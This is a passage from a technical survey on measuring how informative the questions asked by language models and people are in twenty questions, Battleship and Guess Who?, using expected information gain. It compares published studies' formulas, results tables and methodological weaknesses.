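*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses much longer lists, but only for scoring, and the asker never sees them. One list has 405 common animals, places, foods and objects, and the other has 188 more general things. After each game, a program replays the questions against one of the lists and calculates the share of the remaining uncertainty that each question was expected to remove. The table gives the averages with two models as answerer.

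| Asker | Common, GPT-5-mini answers | Common, Qwen3-30B answers | Things, GPT-5-mini answers | Things, Qwen3-30B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.3% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 16.8% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 16.7% | 15.4% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 15.6% | 17.8% | 16.4% | 18.2% |

A player who halved the 405 candidates every turn and always heard the truth would average about 34 percent over nine questions, starting at 12 percent and finishing at 100, so these percentages are not shares of an ideal score. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored higher than the two smaller open models every time, but which of the two GPT-5 models led depended on who was answering.

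The study includes the most careful check of list-based scoring so far. A graduate-level annotator saw the list and the earlier answers, then chose which of two questions would narrow the possibilities more. The annotator chose the higher-scoring question in 76.5 percent of 200 pairs, and in 86.5 percent of the pairs where they were most confident. The labels that a model gave the candidates also matched a human's on 91 to 93 percent of another 300 questions. The list may be a weaker point, because the "things" games have 200 targets but only 188 candidates for scoring. Unless some targets repeat, at least 12 are missing from the list.

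### How good is halving the list?

All these comparisons treat an even split as ideal. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that halving the list identifies the target in as few questions as possible, even in the worst case, if the number of candidates is a power of two and the asker may ask anything, including "Is it item 1 or item 3?" Their analysis assumes that the language model supplying the labels makes no mistakes.

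They also show that EIG doesn't account for an opponent who chooses the target. Their example has three candidates and three questions, and each question gets a "no" for a different candidate. All three questions have an EIG of 0.92 bits. But if the asker always starts with the same one, the opponent can pick a candidate that takes two questions to identify. An asker who chooses the first question at random needs 1.67 questions on average.

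*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) tests language models on a version of twenty questions about objects and their physical properties. A simple program that chose questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible beat every model tested. It succeeded in 51.2 percent of games, after an average of 4.6 turns. In many of the games it lost, it narrowed the possibilities efficiently but settled on the wrong object.

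## Twenty questions without a list of candidates

Most people play twenty questions without a list of candidates, so the hidden thing can be whatever the answerer thinks of. This makes questions harder to score, because expected information gain depends on the probability of each possibility, and the players haven't agreed on what the possibilities are. The score therefore depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation.

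*Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) gives an example from a game about celebrities in which the asker has learned that the person is known for the arts and not for science. Rainforth's team then took 200 separate guesses from a language model. The model named Vincent van Gogh 93 times, Salvador Dalí 44 times, Frida Kahlo 37 times, and three other people a total of 26 times.

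The EIG of "Is it Van Gogh?" depends on the asker's beliefs. If the asker's probabilities match those frequencies, it is just under 1 bit, close to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. It falls to 0.65 bits if the asker considers the six people equally likely, and to 0.01 bits if the asker considers a thousand artists equally likely.

Researchers have tried two approaches when there is no list of candidates. One uses a second model or a database to track what the answers have revealed. The other uses the beliefs of the model asking the questions.

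### Outside judges

Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) used outside judges in *GuessingGame*. In the game, a model has up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object and may ask open questions, such as "What material is it made of?", as well as yes/no questions. They ran 858 games in each setting, one for each object, mostly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as both asker and answerer.

Their first measure follows concepts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", instead of objects. After each answer, a model called the Interpreter lists relevant concepts and gives each a score r between −1 and 1 for how strongly the answer supports it. A negative score counts as support for the opposite, so −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic". Each concept c that the Interpreter mentions then gets a new weight:

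b(c) × exp(αr) if the concept already had probability b(c)

exp(αr) if the concept is new

Hutson and colleagues set α to 1. Concepts that the Interpreter doesn't mention keep their old weight, and the program rescales all the weights to add up to one. If b′ is the new set of probabilities, the information gain is

gain = Σ b′(c) log [b′(c) / max(b(c), 10⁻¹²)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The constant 10⁻¹² prevents division by zero when a concept is new.

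That tiny number has a large effect. Suppose four concepts have a probability of one quarter each, and an answer supports "metal" with a score of 0.9. If "metal" is one of the four, the gain is 0.14 bits. If "metal" is new, the formula as printed gives 27.5 bits, about 200 times as much. The measure therefore mostly rewards answers that bring up something new, which is a reasonable goal for a question but isn't a reduction in uncertainty. The concepts also aren't rival hypotheses. A knife is metal, sharp and a kitchen tool at once, yet the three concepts have to share a total probability of one.

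The second measure uses ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". A program compares the wording of the answer with the concepts in the database and picks out those with a similarity of at least 0.60. It keeps every object that the database links to at least one of those concepts and drops the rest. If D is the set of objects before the answer and D′ the set after it,

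gain = log₂ (|D| / |D′|)

where the bars mean the number of objects in the set. Going from 8,000 objects to 2,000 is a gain of 2 bits. This measure needs no second language model, but it can only use facts that are in the database, and Hutson and colleagues warn that its coverage of unusual objects is thin. Matching by similarity may also miss the point of an answer. "It isn't made of metal" has a good deal in common with "metal".

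### Gains after the answer

Both formulas measure the gain once the answer is known, so neither is an EIG, which averages the gain over all possible answers. A lucky guess can therefore score very highly on the ConceptNet measure, as it could in the game with forty cities.

The two formulas also differ from an entropy calculation when an answer leaves the asker less certain. In the earlier example, where the dog had a probability of one half, a "no" to "Is it the dog?" raised the asker's entropy from 2.40 to 2.81 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for that answer is 1 bit, because the asker's beliefs changed a lot even though they became less certain. With proper Bayesian updating over rival hypotheses, these differences average out, and the mean divergence equals the EIG. The concept measure doesn't update that way, so its average may not equal the EIG.

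### What the two measures predict

Hutson and colleagues tested whether games with higher gains were shorter. They used an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the logarithm of game length and can include games that never reached the answer. The coefficient for the concept measure was −0.57. Since exp(−0.57) is about 0.57, a gain one standard deviation higher was associated with games 43 percent shorter. For ConceptNet the coefficient was −0.21, or 19 percent shorter. The rank correlation between average gain and game length was −0.63 for the concept measure. For ConceptNet, the paper gives it as −0.21 in one place and −0.25 in another.

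Some of this relationship may come from how the average is calculated. A game starts with no concepts, so every concept in the first answer is new. By the printed formula, a first answer that introduces three concepts scores at least 38 bits, however good or bad the question was. That answer adds nearly 8 bits to the average of a five-question game, but less than 2 to the average of a twenty-question game. Short games would then have high averages even if their questions were ordinary.

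The correlation between average gain and game length was strongest in human games. Two of the paper's authors, whom it calls experts, and two volunteers new to the task each played 40 games, and the researchers later scored their questions with the concept measure. The rank correlation was −0.95 for the experts and −0.90 for the volunteers, compared with −0.33 to −0.69 for models. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the measure captures how informative a question is, whoever asks it, though they call this evidence preliminary. It is weak evidence, because there were only four players and there is a built-in link between short games and high averages.

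The two measures rank some types of question differently. Questions about an object's attributes, such as its size or material, ranked highest on both. Questions about where an object is found ranked last on the concept measure but second on ConceptNet. Direct guesses were above average on the concept measure and below average on ConceptNet.

They do agree that open questions beat yes/no questions, which fits the fact that an open question can yield more than 1 bit. But 94 percent of Llama 3.3's questions were yes/no, and it won 39.4 percent of its games. When the researchers allowed only open questions, apart from direct guesses, it won 97.4 percent, and its average won game fell from 23.3 questions to 8.3. Without restrictions, it sometimes went through places one at a time, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two questions of the same type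 in a row raised its success rate to 80 percent.

### The asker's own beliefs

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, take the probabilities from the model that is asking. Nobody gives it a list, so it has to make one. Before each question, the method goes through these steps:

1. The model names a varied set of things that would fit the answers so far.
2. The model checks each of them against every earlier answer, and a program drops those that don't fit.
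3. The program adds the survivors from the previous turn, removes duplicates and gives every candidate the same probability.
4. The model proposes several questions. For each question and each candidate, it gives the probability of a "yes".
5. The program calculates the EIG of each question, and the model asks the one with the highest.

Step 3 discards the model's own estimates of how likely each candidate is. Choudhury and colleagues do this because language models tend to concentrate on a few candidates, as with Van Gogh, and often name things that earlier answers have ruled out. But when candidates are equally probable, a category's probability depends on how finely the model divides it. If the model lists six kinds of whale and one insect, whales get six times the probability of insects.

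The experiments tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with twenty yes/no questions per game. The table gives the six models' average success rate with the full method, with versions that change one part of it, and with two simpler ways of playing.

| How the model chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
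| Asks directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Writes down its reasoning, then asks | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Full method, but with its unfiltered beliefs | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| Full method, but the model picks the best question itself | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Full method, but picks the question with the least predictable answer | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Full method | 86% | 74% | 52% |

With unfiltered beliefs, calculating EIG was no better than asking directly, and for things it was worse. Even a correct formula helps little when the probabilities are bad. In the fourth row, the model had the same candidates and questions as in the full method, but it was much worse than the program at choosing between the questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose better.

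Choudhury and colleagues use EIG to choose questions, but they report how many games each model won, not its average EIG. Averages would be hard to compare across models because each model's EIG would be calculated from its own list of candidates. If a model listed only two animals, both wrong, a question that distinguished between them would still have an EIG of one bit.

By using EIG as a training reward instead, Hartmann and colleagues more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters.

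### When an unpredictable answer is worthless

The second-to-last row of that table is a version that uses only the uncertainty of the answer. This uncertainty equals EIG when the answerer is truthful and every candidate has a clear yes or no answer, and scoring by an annotated list usually relies on that equivalence. The two differ when some questions have no clear answer.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the asker already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. They chose the numbers in this example to make the point.

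| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the target were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Was this person born in the nineteenth century? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

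The asker can barely predict the answer to the heavy metal question, and could predict it only slightly better if told that the target was Barack Obama or Elvis Presley. A "yes" would therefore provide almost no information about who the person is.

In general, if p(h) is the probability of a "yes" when the target is h, and all candidates are equally likely,

EIG = H_b(average of p(h)) − average of H_b(p(h))

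where H_b is binary entropy, as before. Take ten candidates. If the model gives every one of them a 0.3 chance of a "yes", the answer has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, all of which would remain if the target were known, and the EIG is zero. If five candidates have a 0.95 chance of a "yes" and five have a 0.05 chance, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Only 0.29 bits of that would remain, so the question earns 0.71 bits.

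Grand and colleagues make the same subtraction in Collaborative Battleship, but they subtract a fixed amount for every question, whereas here the amount depends on the question. Both terms use the same probabilities, so the calculation needs no additional ones. Leaving out the second term lowered the average success rate by 9 points for animals, 20 for celebrities and 10 for things.

The subtraction also depends on what the asker knows. If 30 percent of the candidate celebrities prefer thrash to other kinds of metal, a fan who knows which ones do can expect 0.88 bits from asking about it. A model that doesn't know would learn nothing useful from the answer, so the method is right to steer it towards something it does know about.

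Outside guessing games, the difference can be even larger. For example, to find out which films somebody enjoys, one could ask about their favourite ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict but has no bearing on films.

### Whether the beliefs follow Bayes' rule

An EIG calculated from a model's own beliefs describes the model's next step only if the model updates those beliefs as the formula assumes. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether five open models from Alibaba, Google and Microsoft do this in games about 40 animals.

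They got the model's beliefs in two ways. First, they asked how likely it was that each candidate fitted all the earlier answers taken together, and rescaled the replies to add up to one. Then they asked about each answer separately and combined the replies by Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying them:

p(h after k answers) ∝ p(answer 1 given h) × p(answer 2 given h) × … × p(answer k given h)

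A consistent model would produce the same probabilities both ways. Suppose the only candidates are an otter and a beaver. The model gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 for either animal, and the second a probability of 0.8 for the otter and 0.4 for the beaver. The products are 0.72 for the otter and 0.36 for the beaver, so the otter should have a probability of two thirds. If the model gives the otter 90 percent when it considers both answers together, its probabilities violate Bayes' rule.

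Without written reasoning, all five models were doing this badly after only a few questions. By the end, they gave the correct animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a player who used Bayes' rule throughout would have, and the weaker models had almost no success. Reasoning before answering made the three models that can do it far more consistent. The best of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

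Some of the departures from Bayes' rule may be reasonable. The test multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known, but two questions can overlap. A model that is unsure whether capybaras swim might give a 0.5 chance of "yes" to both "Does it swim?" and "Does it spend time in water?" The product is 0.25, but if both answers depend on the same missing fact, a sensible joint probability is nearer 0.5.

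An open game also requires deliberately breaking Bayes' rule, under which anything that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the model's first list left out the aardvark, no answer could add it. Filbry and colleagues therefore let the model add new animals on every turn, as Choudhury and colleagues do.

A model's answers about animals can be consistent and still be wrong. To check the models against known answers, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and their properties and gave the models every probability they needed. In one example, a single measurement should have left one protein at 96.7 percent and another at 3.3 percent. Gemma 4 31B put them at 64.3 and 35.7 percent without reasoning, and gave the correct figures with reasoning. It had picked the right protein even without reasoning, so its error there was evidently in the arithmetic.

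They found another kind of inconsistency when they asked related questions in separate conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election, and a 55 percent chance that somebody else would when asked in a new conversation. Such contradictions were much rarer when the model's earlier reply was included in the conversation. Methods that collect a model's probabilities through separate requests may therefore get inconsistent ones.

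Filbry and colleagues compared the program-driven method of Choudhury and colleagues with a single prompt, in which they told the model to think of up to ten animals that were still possible, propose up to ten questions, calculate the EIG of each and ask the best. With three reasoning models from 2026, the prompt worked as well as the program, and better at some stages of the game. These models can evidently follow the procedure when it is spelled out, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do anything like it unprompted.

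### Enforcing the rule from outside

In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) have a program apply Bayes' rule to probabilities that a model writes out as numbers, rather than testing whether the model follows the rule itself. The program looks several questions ahead before choosing one. The method does need a list of candidates, here 111 animals, objects, places and foods, but the results show what happens when a program treats a model's judgements as accurate.

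The program softens each probability P before using it:

P′ = 0.7 × P + 0.3

A candidate that flatly contradicts an answer keeps 30 percent of its weight relative to one that fits perfectly. This is equivalent to assuming that about 23 percent of answers are wrong, more than twice the rate that Grand and colleagues assume in Battleship.

| Method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as asker and answerer | Games won | Questions per won game |
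|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 57.7% | 7.7 |
| Rules out every candidate that contradicts an answer | 60.4% | 7.1 |
| Same, but with softened judgements | 90.1% | 12.3 |
| Softened numerical probabilities (the full method) | 82.9% | 11.7 |

Strict elimination, which Bayes' rule requires if every judgement is certain, failed in four games out of ten. In those games, the right answer wasn't among the top three candidates, so the program had presumably ruled it out. At about seven questions per game, this failure rate would result if the asker's judgement contradicted the answerer's on roughly 7 percent of questions, even though both were the same model.

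Softening the judgements fixed most of this but made games longer. Asking the model for numerical probabilities instead of a plain yes or no did not improve results further in this game, and the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. In a murder mystery with five suspects, where evidence is rarely clear-cut, using probabilities raised the success rate from 33 to 46 percent.

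### People and models without a list

The best-known comparison with people, *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 108 volunteers played games of up to twenty turns with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge. Removing careless games left 201. The volunteers and the models had to guess the same 30 things and 30 celebrities.

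| Player | Things | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 59% |
| Claude 2 | 29% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 41% |
| People | 24% | 31% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11% | 5% |

GPT-4 won about twice as often as people did. The study measured success rates but not the players' EIG, so a better player may have asked better questions or known more. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's questions about celebrities often drew on specialist knowledge, while people tended to guess names. The human players were also unpaid volunteers, and could choose to see what GPT-3.5 would have asked on the previous turn.

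One of their side experiments comes closer to comparing the questions themselves. They kept each game unchanged up to the last turn and then had Vicuna 7B, a weak model, finish it. A win scored 1, minus a little if the game was long. When the target was a celebrity, Vicuna scored much higher on average after GPT-4's questions than after people's (0.19 against 0.03), but when it was a thing, the averages were nearly the same (0.12 against 0.11). When GPT-4 took the last turn, it scored much higher after its own questions than after people's in both games, perhaps because it follows its own line of questioning more easily.

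The more recent human games in Hutson and colleagues had the opposite result. The two authors won 96.3 percent of their games and the two volunteers 88.8 percent. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 won 39.4 percent, GPT-4o 64.1 percent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 74.1 percent. Players had 50 turns instead of twenty and could ask open questions. The open questions probably helped people more, since Llama hardly used them. When GPT-4o had to ask open questions, it won 98.5 percent of its games in an average of 6.9 questions, compared with 7.0 for the authors.

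Neither study can therefore show whether people or models ask better questions, and four players are too few to represent people in general. Arnould and colleagues also cite AR-Bench, a 2025 set of tests that includes murder mysteries, as evidence that models were still worse than people at gathering information by asking questions. The models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. A fair test of current models would have to give them and people the same instructions and kinds of question, and score both against the same set of beliefs.

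## Whether more informative questions win more games

More information should help a player win, but only if the player uses it well. Hutson and colleagues found that games of GuessingGame were shorter when the questions gained more information, though part of that link may come from how they calculated the average. In Collaborative Battleship, pairs of people who asked more questions also found the ships more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but this may be because keen players both ask more questions and aim more carefully. Grand and colleagues ran a better test with three language models by improving their questions while leaving the rest of their play unchanged.

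### Three changes to a Battleship player

On each turn, a Captain decides whether to ask or shoot, and then what to ask or where to shoot. Grand and colleagues had a program take over these decisions, using the same weighted sample of possible boards from which it calculates EIG.

To improve the questions, the program uses best-of-k selection on up to ten candidates from the model.

To improve the shots, the program looks at each hidden tile and adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there. It fires at the tile with the highest total. The model still writes the questions and decides when to ask them.

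To decide between asking and shooting, the program looks one step ahead. It takes the best candidate question, works out how likely the best shot would be to hit after a "yes" and after a "no", and averages the two according to how likely each answer is. It asks the question if

0.95 × average chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

The factor of 0.95 gives a slight preference to shooting at once. Suppose the best tile has a 40 percent chance of a hit, and a question is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". The best tile would have a 60 percent chance after a "yes" and a 35 percent chance after a "no". The average is 47.5 percent, or 45.1 percent after the discount, which is still above 40, so the program asks the question.

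A question can raise this average only if the answer might change where the Captain shoots. If the same tile would be the best target after either answer, its average chance of a hit is exactly what it was before, and the program shoots. This holds however high the question's EIG is. (The printed formula averages the chances for one fixed tile, which would mean never asking. The program did ask, so it presumably picks the best tile separately for each answer.)

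Grand and colleagues measure success with a targeting score called F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. It works out as

F1 = 2 × hits / (shots + ship tiles)

A Captain who finds all 14 ship tiles in 28 shots scores 0.67, and one who finds them in 20 scores 0.82.

### What each change did

The table shows the average F1 over 54 games for each version. Grand and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with all three changes because of the cost.

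| Version | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Better questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Better shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Better questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| All three changes | 0.764 | 0.782 | – |

Better questions alone hardly helped the two weaker models, Llama and GPT-4o. Llama's average EIG nearly doubled, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, and its redundant questions almost disappeared, but its F1 rose by only 0.026. GPT-4o's F1 rose by 0.021. Better shots raised F1 much more, by 0.318 for Llama and 0.277 for GPT-4o, while both models still wrote their own questions.

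The weaker models evidently had trouble turning answers into good shots. With better questions, Llama's expected information gain rose to about 7 bits per game, but it still scored far below the 0.614 of a program that asks no questions and always fires at the tile most likely to hold a ship. People scored 0.615, so their questions seem to have done little more than make up for less accurate shots.

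The value of the questions is easier to see when the program takes all the shots. The next table shows the estimated information each Captain gained per game, which is the average EIG multiplied by the number of questions.

| Source of the questions | Information per game | F1 | Shots per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 bits | 0.614 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5, best of several | 3.6 bits | 0.722 | 22.4 |
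| GPT-5 | 3.8 bits | 0.708 | 23.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8 bits | 0.685 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 bits | 0.727 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of several | 5.8 bits | 0.753 | 21.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout, best of several | 6.7 bits | 0.741 | 21.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, best of several, with lookahead | 7.3 bits | 0.764 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o, best of several, with lookahead | 7.7 bits | 0.782 | 20.1 |

In Battleship, more information generally goes with a higher score, though the first 4 bits help more than the next 4. Choosing better questions raised Llama's F1 by 0.056 when the program chose the shots, about twice the gain when Llama chose its own. For GPT-4o, the gain was about the same either way.

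The timing of questions may matter too. Llama tends to ask all its questions at the start, whereas people and GPT-5 save some for later. That could be why GPT-5 did better than Llama with about the same amount of information. The lookahead spread the questions out, but it also led GPT-4o to ask 15 questions per game instead of 11.6, so its benefit can't be attributed to timing alone.

### GPT-5 and the headline figures

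GPT-5's average EIG rose from 0.470 to 0.499 bits with better questions, while its F1 fell from 0.716 to 0.698, a drop small enough to be chance. GPT-5 also asked slightly fewer questions, so its expected information per game rose by only about 0.1 bits, compared with more than 3 bits for Llama. A gain that small could hardly have improved its play much, so the result is weak evidence on whether more information helps a strong player.

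Having the program choose its shots did not help GPT-5 either. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already be using effective versions of both strategies internally. The scores fit that explanation for shooting, since GPT-5 aimed about as well as the program.

The paper's abstract reports that the method raises EIG by up to 0.227 bits ("94.2% of the achievable noise ceiling"), but the two figures come from different models. Llama gained 0.227 bits, which brought it to 0.469 bits, or 88 percent of the 0.531-bit maximum. GPT-5 reached about 94 percent but gained only 0.029 bits. The abstract's F1 gains, 0.303 to 0.374, leave out the lookahead. With all three changes, the gains are 0.332 for GPT-4o and 0.397 for Llama.

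Llama's win rate also rose from 8 to 82 percent against people and from 0 to 67 percent against GPT-5. Grand and colleagues calculated these rates by comparing the Captains' separate games on the same boards and counting whoever sank all the ships in fewer shots as the winner.

By then, the program was choosing the question, the shot and when to ask, while Llama only suggested questions. The program scored 0.614 without any questions and 0.764 with Llama's, so the suggestions still mattered. The paper puts the cost at about 1 percent of GPT-5's, but this appears to cover only the text that Llama processed and to leave out GPT-5, which was still answering the questions.

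### Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, a board game in which players identify a character from traits such as hair colour and hats. They added 76 characters generated by GPT-5 to the usual 24, allowed eight questions and one guess, and ran 60 games for each version. GPT-5 also answered the questions. The lookahead wasn't needed because the player always used all eight questions before guessing.

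"Better guess" in the table means that the program named the likeliest character.

| Version | Llama 4 Scout, games won | Llama 4 Scout, average EIG | GPT-4o, games won | GPT-4o, average EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 0.413 bits | 62% | 0.454 bits |
| Better questions | 45% | 0.478 bits | 73% | 0.512 bits |
| Better guess | 55% | 0.436 bits | 67% | 0.455 bits |
| Both | 72% | 0.478 bits | 90% | 0.506 bits |

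Better questions seem to matter more here than in Battleship. Alone, they raised the success rate by 15 percentage points for Llama and 11 for GPT-4o, although chance could explain gains of that size in 60 games. When the program also made the guess, better questions added 17 points for Llama and 23 for GPT-4o. Neither model asked many redundant questions to begin with (0.6 percent for Llama and none for GPT-4o), so the improvement came from questions that divided the characters more evenly.

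The rules probably explain part of the difference. A Battleship player who lacks information can still find ships by shooting, and each shot reveals something. In this version of Guess Who?, a player who has narrowed 100 characters to four after eight questions has only a one-in-four chance of winning.

The EIG scores look too low for these success rates. None is above 0.531 bits, so they appear to have been calculated, as in Battleship, on the assumption that one answer in ten is wrong. Eight such answers could provide at most 4.2 bits. Picking the right character out of 100 in 90 percent of games takes at least 5.5 bits, so the actual answers must have been much more reliable.

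In the usual game of Guess Who?, two players race to identify each other's character, so the most informative question is not always the best. Suppose a player has four candidates left and the opponent is certain to win on the next turn. A question that divides the four evenly gains 1 bit, but the player then loses, whereas naming one of the four gains an expected 0.81 bits and wins a quarter of the time. Nica (2016), in *Optimal Strategy in “Guess Who?”*, worked out the best strategy for a simplified version of the race and found that the player who is behind should make bold guesses like this. Cushing, Gipp and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal play in 'Guess Who?'*, have since proved an optimal strategy for the official rules.

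### When an even split is a bad start

Even without an opponent, the question with the highest EIG is not always the best one to start with. Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018), in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, show this with a game about eight equally likely monsters. The player may ask only about certain features. If the monsters are numbered 1 to 8, the useful questions ask whether the target is in one of these groups:

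- {1, 2, 3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3}
- {5, 6, 7}
- {1}, {2}, {5} or {6}

Asking about {1, 2, 3, 4} divides the monsters evenly and has an EIG of 1 bit, while asking about {1, 2, 3} divides them three to five and has an EIG of 0.954 bits.

The even split leaves no good questions, because every permitted question then separates just one of the four remaining monsters from the other three. If the answer is "yes", monsters 1 to 4 remain, and asking about {1, 2, 3}, for example, only tests whether the target is monster 4. The same is true of monsters 5 to 8 after a "no".

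Starting with {1, 2, 3} works better. After a "no", five monsters remain, and asking about {5, 6, 7} splits them three to two. If the answer is "no" again, only 4 and 8 are left, and the question about {1, 2, 3, 4} tells them apart.

The table shows how many questions it takes to be certain of each target.

| Target | Starting with {1, 2, 3, 4} | Starting with {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
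| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.125 |

The uneven start saves one question in every eight games on average. A player can find it by looking only two questions ahead, since the first two questions together have an EIG of 1.91 bits with the uneven start and 1.81 bits with the even one.

Average EIG over whole games would still be higher for the better plan. Both plans gain 3 bits in total, which is 0.96 bits per question with the uneven start and 0.92 with the even one. The planner looks worse only on the EIG of the first question.

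This is consistent with the proof by Cui and colleagues that halving is optimal, because their proof lets the asker group the candidates in any way. Eight monsters can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, but this game's questions allow only 11 of them, including those made by naming a single monster. Questions in ordinary language are similarly limited in practice, because many groups have no convenient description.

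Nelson and colleagues also give an example in which naming one candidate is better than asking about a shared property. The game has ten equally likely candidates, and apart from naming one, the player can ask only about {8, 10}, {7, 9} or {7, 10}. Asking about {7, 10} has an EIG of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.47 for naming candidate 1. But with the best possible play afterward, a game that starts with {7, 10} takes 4.7 questions on average, while one that starts by naming candidate 1 takes 4.4. This is because {7, 10} overlaps with both of the other groups. After a "no", asking about {8, 10} only tests for candidate 8, and asking about {7, 9} only tests for candidate 9.

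### How often planning matters

To see how common such cases are, Nelson and colleagues generated about a million random games with 6 to 18 candidates and checked whether the question with the highest EIG was also the best first question. They prove that it always is when there are fewer than eight candidates or only two constraint-seeking questions. Exceptions were most frequent when the features overlapped and some were much more common than others. With 18 candidates, exceptions made up 10 percent of such games.

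They expect more failures in larger games, but checking this with 100 candidates would take too much computing because it requires finding the best plan. Mathematically, a player who always chooses the question with the highest EIG needs on average at most ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where n is the number of candidates. This limit is loose. For eight candidates it allows about three times as many questions, whereas the actual loss in the monster game is 4 percent.

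People don't seem to plan ahead much either. Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, tested 52 children aged about eight, 99 aged about ten and 101 adults in a game of twenty questions where finding the best first question required planning. The children searched as efficiently as the adults and were just as short-sighted, with both groups mostly choosing questions for what they would reveal immediately.

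A language model that picks the question with the highest EIG on every turn is therefore no more short-sighted than most people, and neither is the program that picks questions in Collaborative Battleship. Grand and colleagues point out that planning further ahead is possible but takes a lot of computation, and they found that looking one step ahead is effective in practice.

### Information that prevents mistakes

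EIG also weights all uncertainty equally, but some information is more useful for winning. In their 2018 paper, Rothe and colleagues compared EIG with expected savings, the number of mistakes a question is expected to prevent in the version of Battleship where the player ends by guessing the colour of each hidden tile.

The calculation assumes that players guess each colour as often as they think it is right. A player who thinks a tile has a 75 percent chance of being water and a 25 percent chance of being red guesses water three times out of four. The chance of a mistake on that tile is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. For the whole board,

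expected mistakes = Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over every tile and every colour it could be, and p is the probability of that colour. A question's expected savings are the expected mistakes before it minus the average expected mistakes after the answer, so the unit is tiles rather than bits.

On the fifteenth board, "How many tiles is the red ship?" has a fairly high EIG but low expected savings, because the player has no idea where the red ship is and knowing its length hardly helps to colour any particular tile. The question about the total number of ship tiles has the same weakness.

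Questions with the same EIG can save different numbers of mistakes. Suppose there are two hidden tiles, and each independently has an even chance of being a ship or water. "Is the left tile a ship?" has an EIG of 1 bit and saves half a mistake on average. "Are the two tiles the same?" also has an EIG of 1 bit but saves no mistakes, because each tile still has an even chance of being a ship after the answer.

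The second question would be useful to a player who could then shoot at one of the tiles, since the result would also reveal the other. Expected savings don't include this benefit because they cover only the guesses a player would make straight after the answer. The lookahead in Collaborative Battleship wouldn't include it either, because the answer doesn't improve the next shot.

People's more inventive questions have much less of an advantage in expected savings than in expected information gain. Questions about a single tile averaged about half a bit less information than all the others, but their expected savings averaged 0.62 tiles, compared with 0.72 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

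People seem to care about preventing mistakes as well as gaining information. When 45 adults ranked questions in the second experiment, expected savings predicted the top choices of 36 of them better than EIG did, although these players never had to colour any tiles. EIG was more closely correlated with the group's average rankings, at 0.89 compared with 0.78 for expected savings. Rothe and colleagues consider the person-by-person comparison more sensitive because it allows for guessing. An earlier study that they cite, in which players could only click on tiles, found that EIG predicted people's choices better.

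The goal-specific EIG in Rothe and colleagues' 2019 paper also leaves out information that doesn't help with the goal. They group boards that give the same result for that goal, add up the probabilities in each group, and measure the uncertainty between groups. For example, if the goal is to learn whether any ships touch, two boards with no touching ships count as the same.

Suppose three boards are possible, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and ships touch only on the first.

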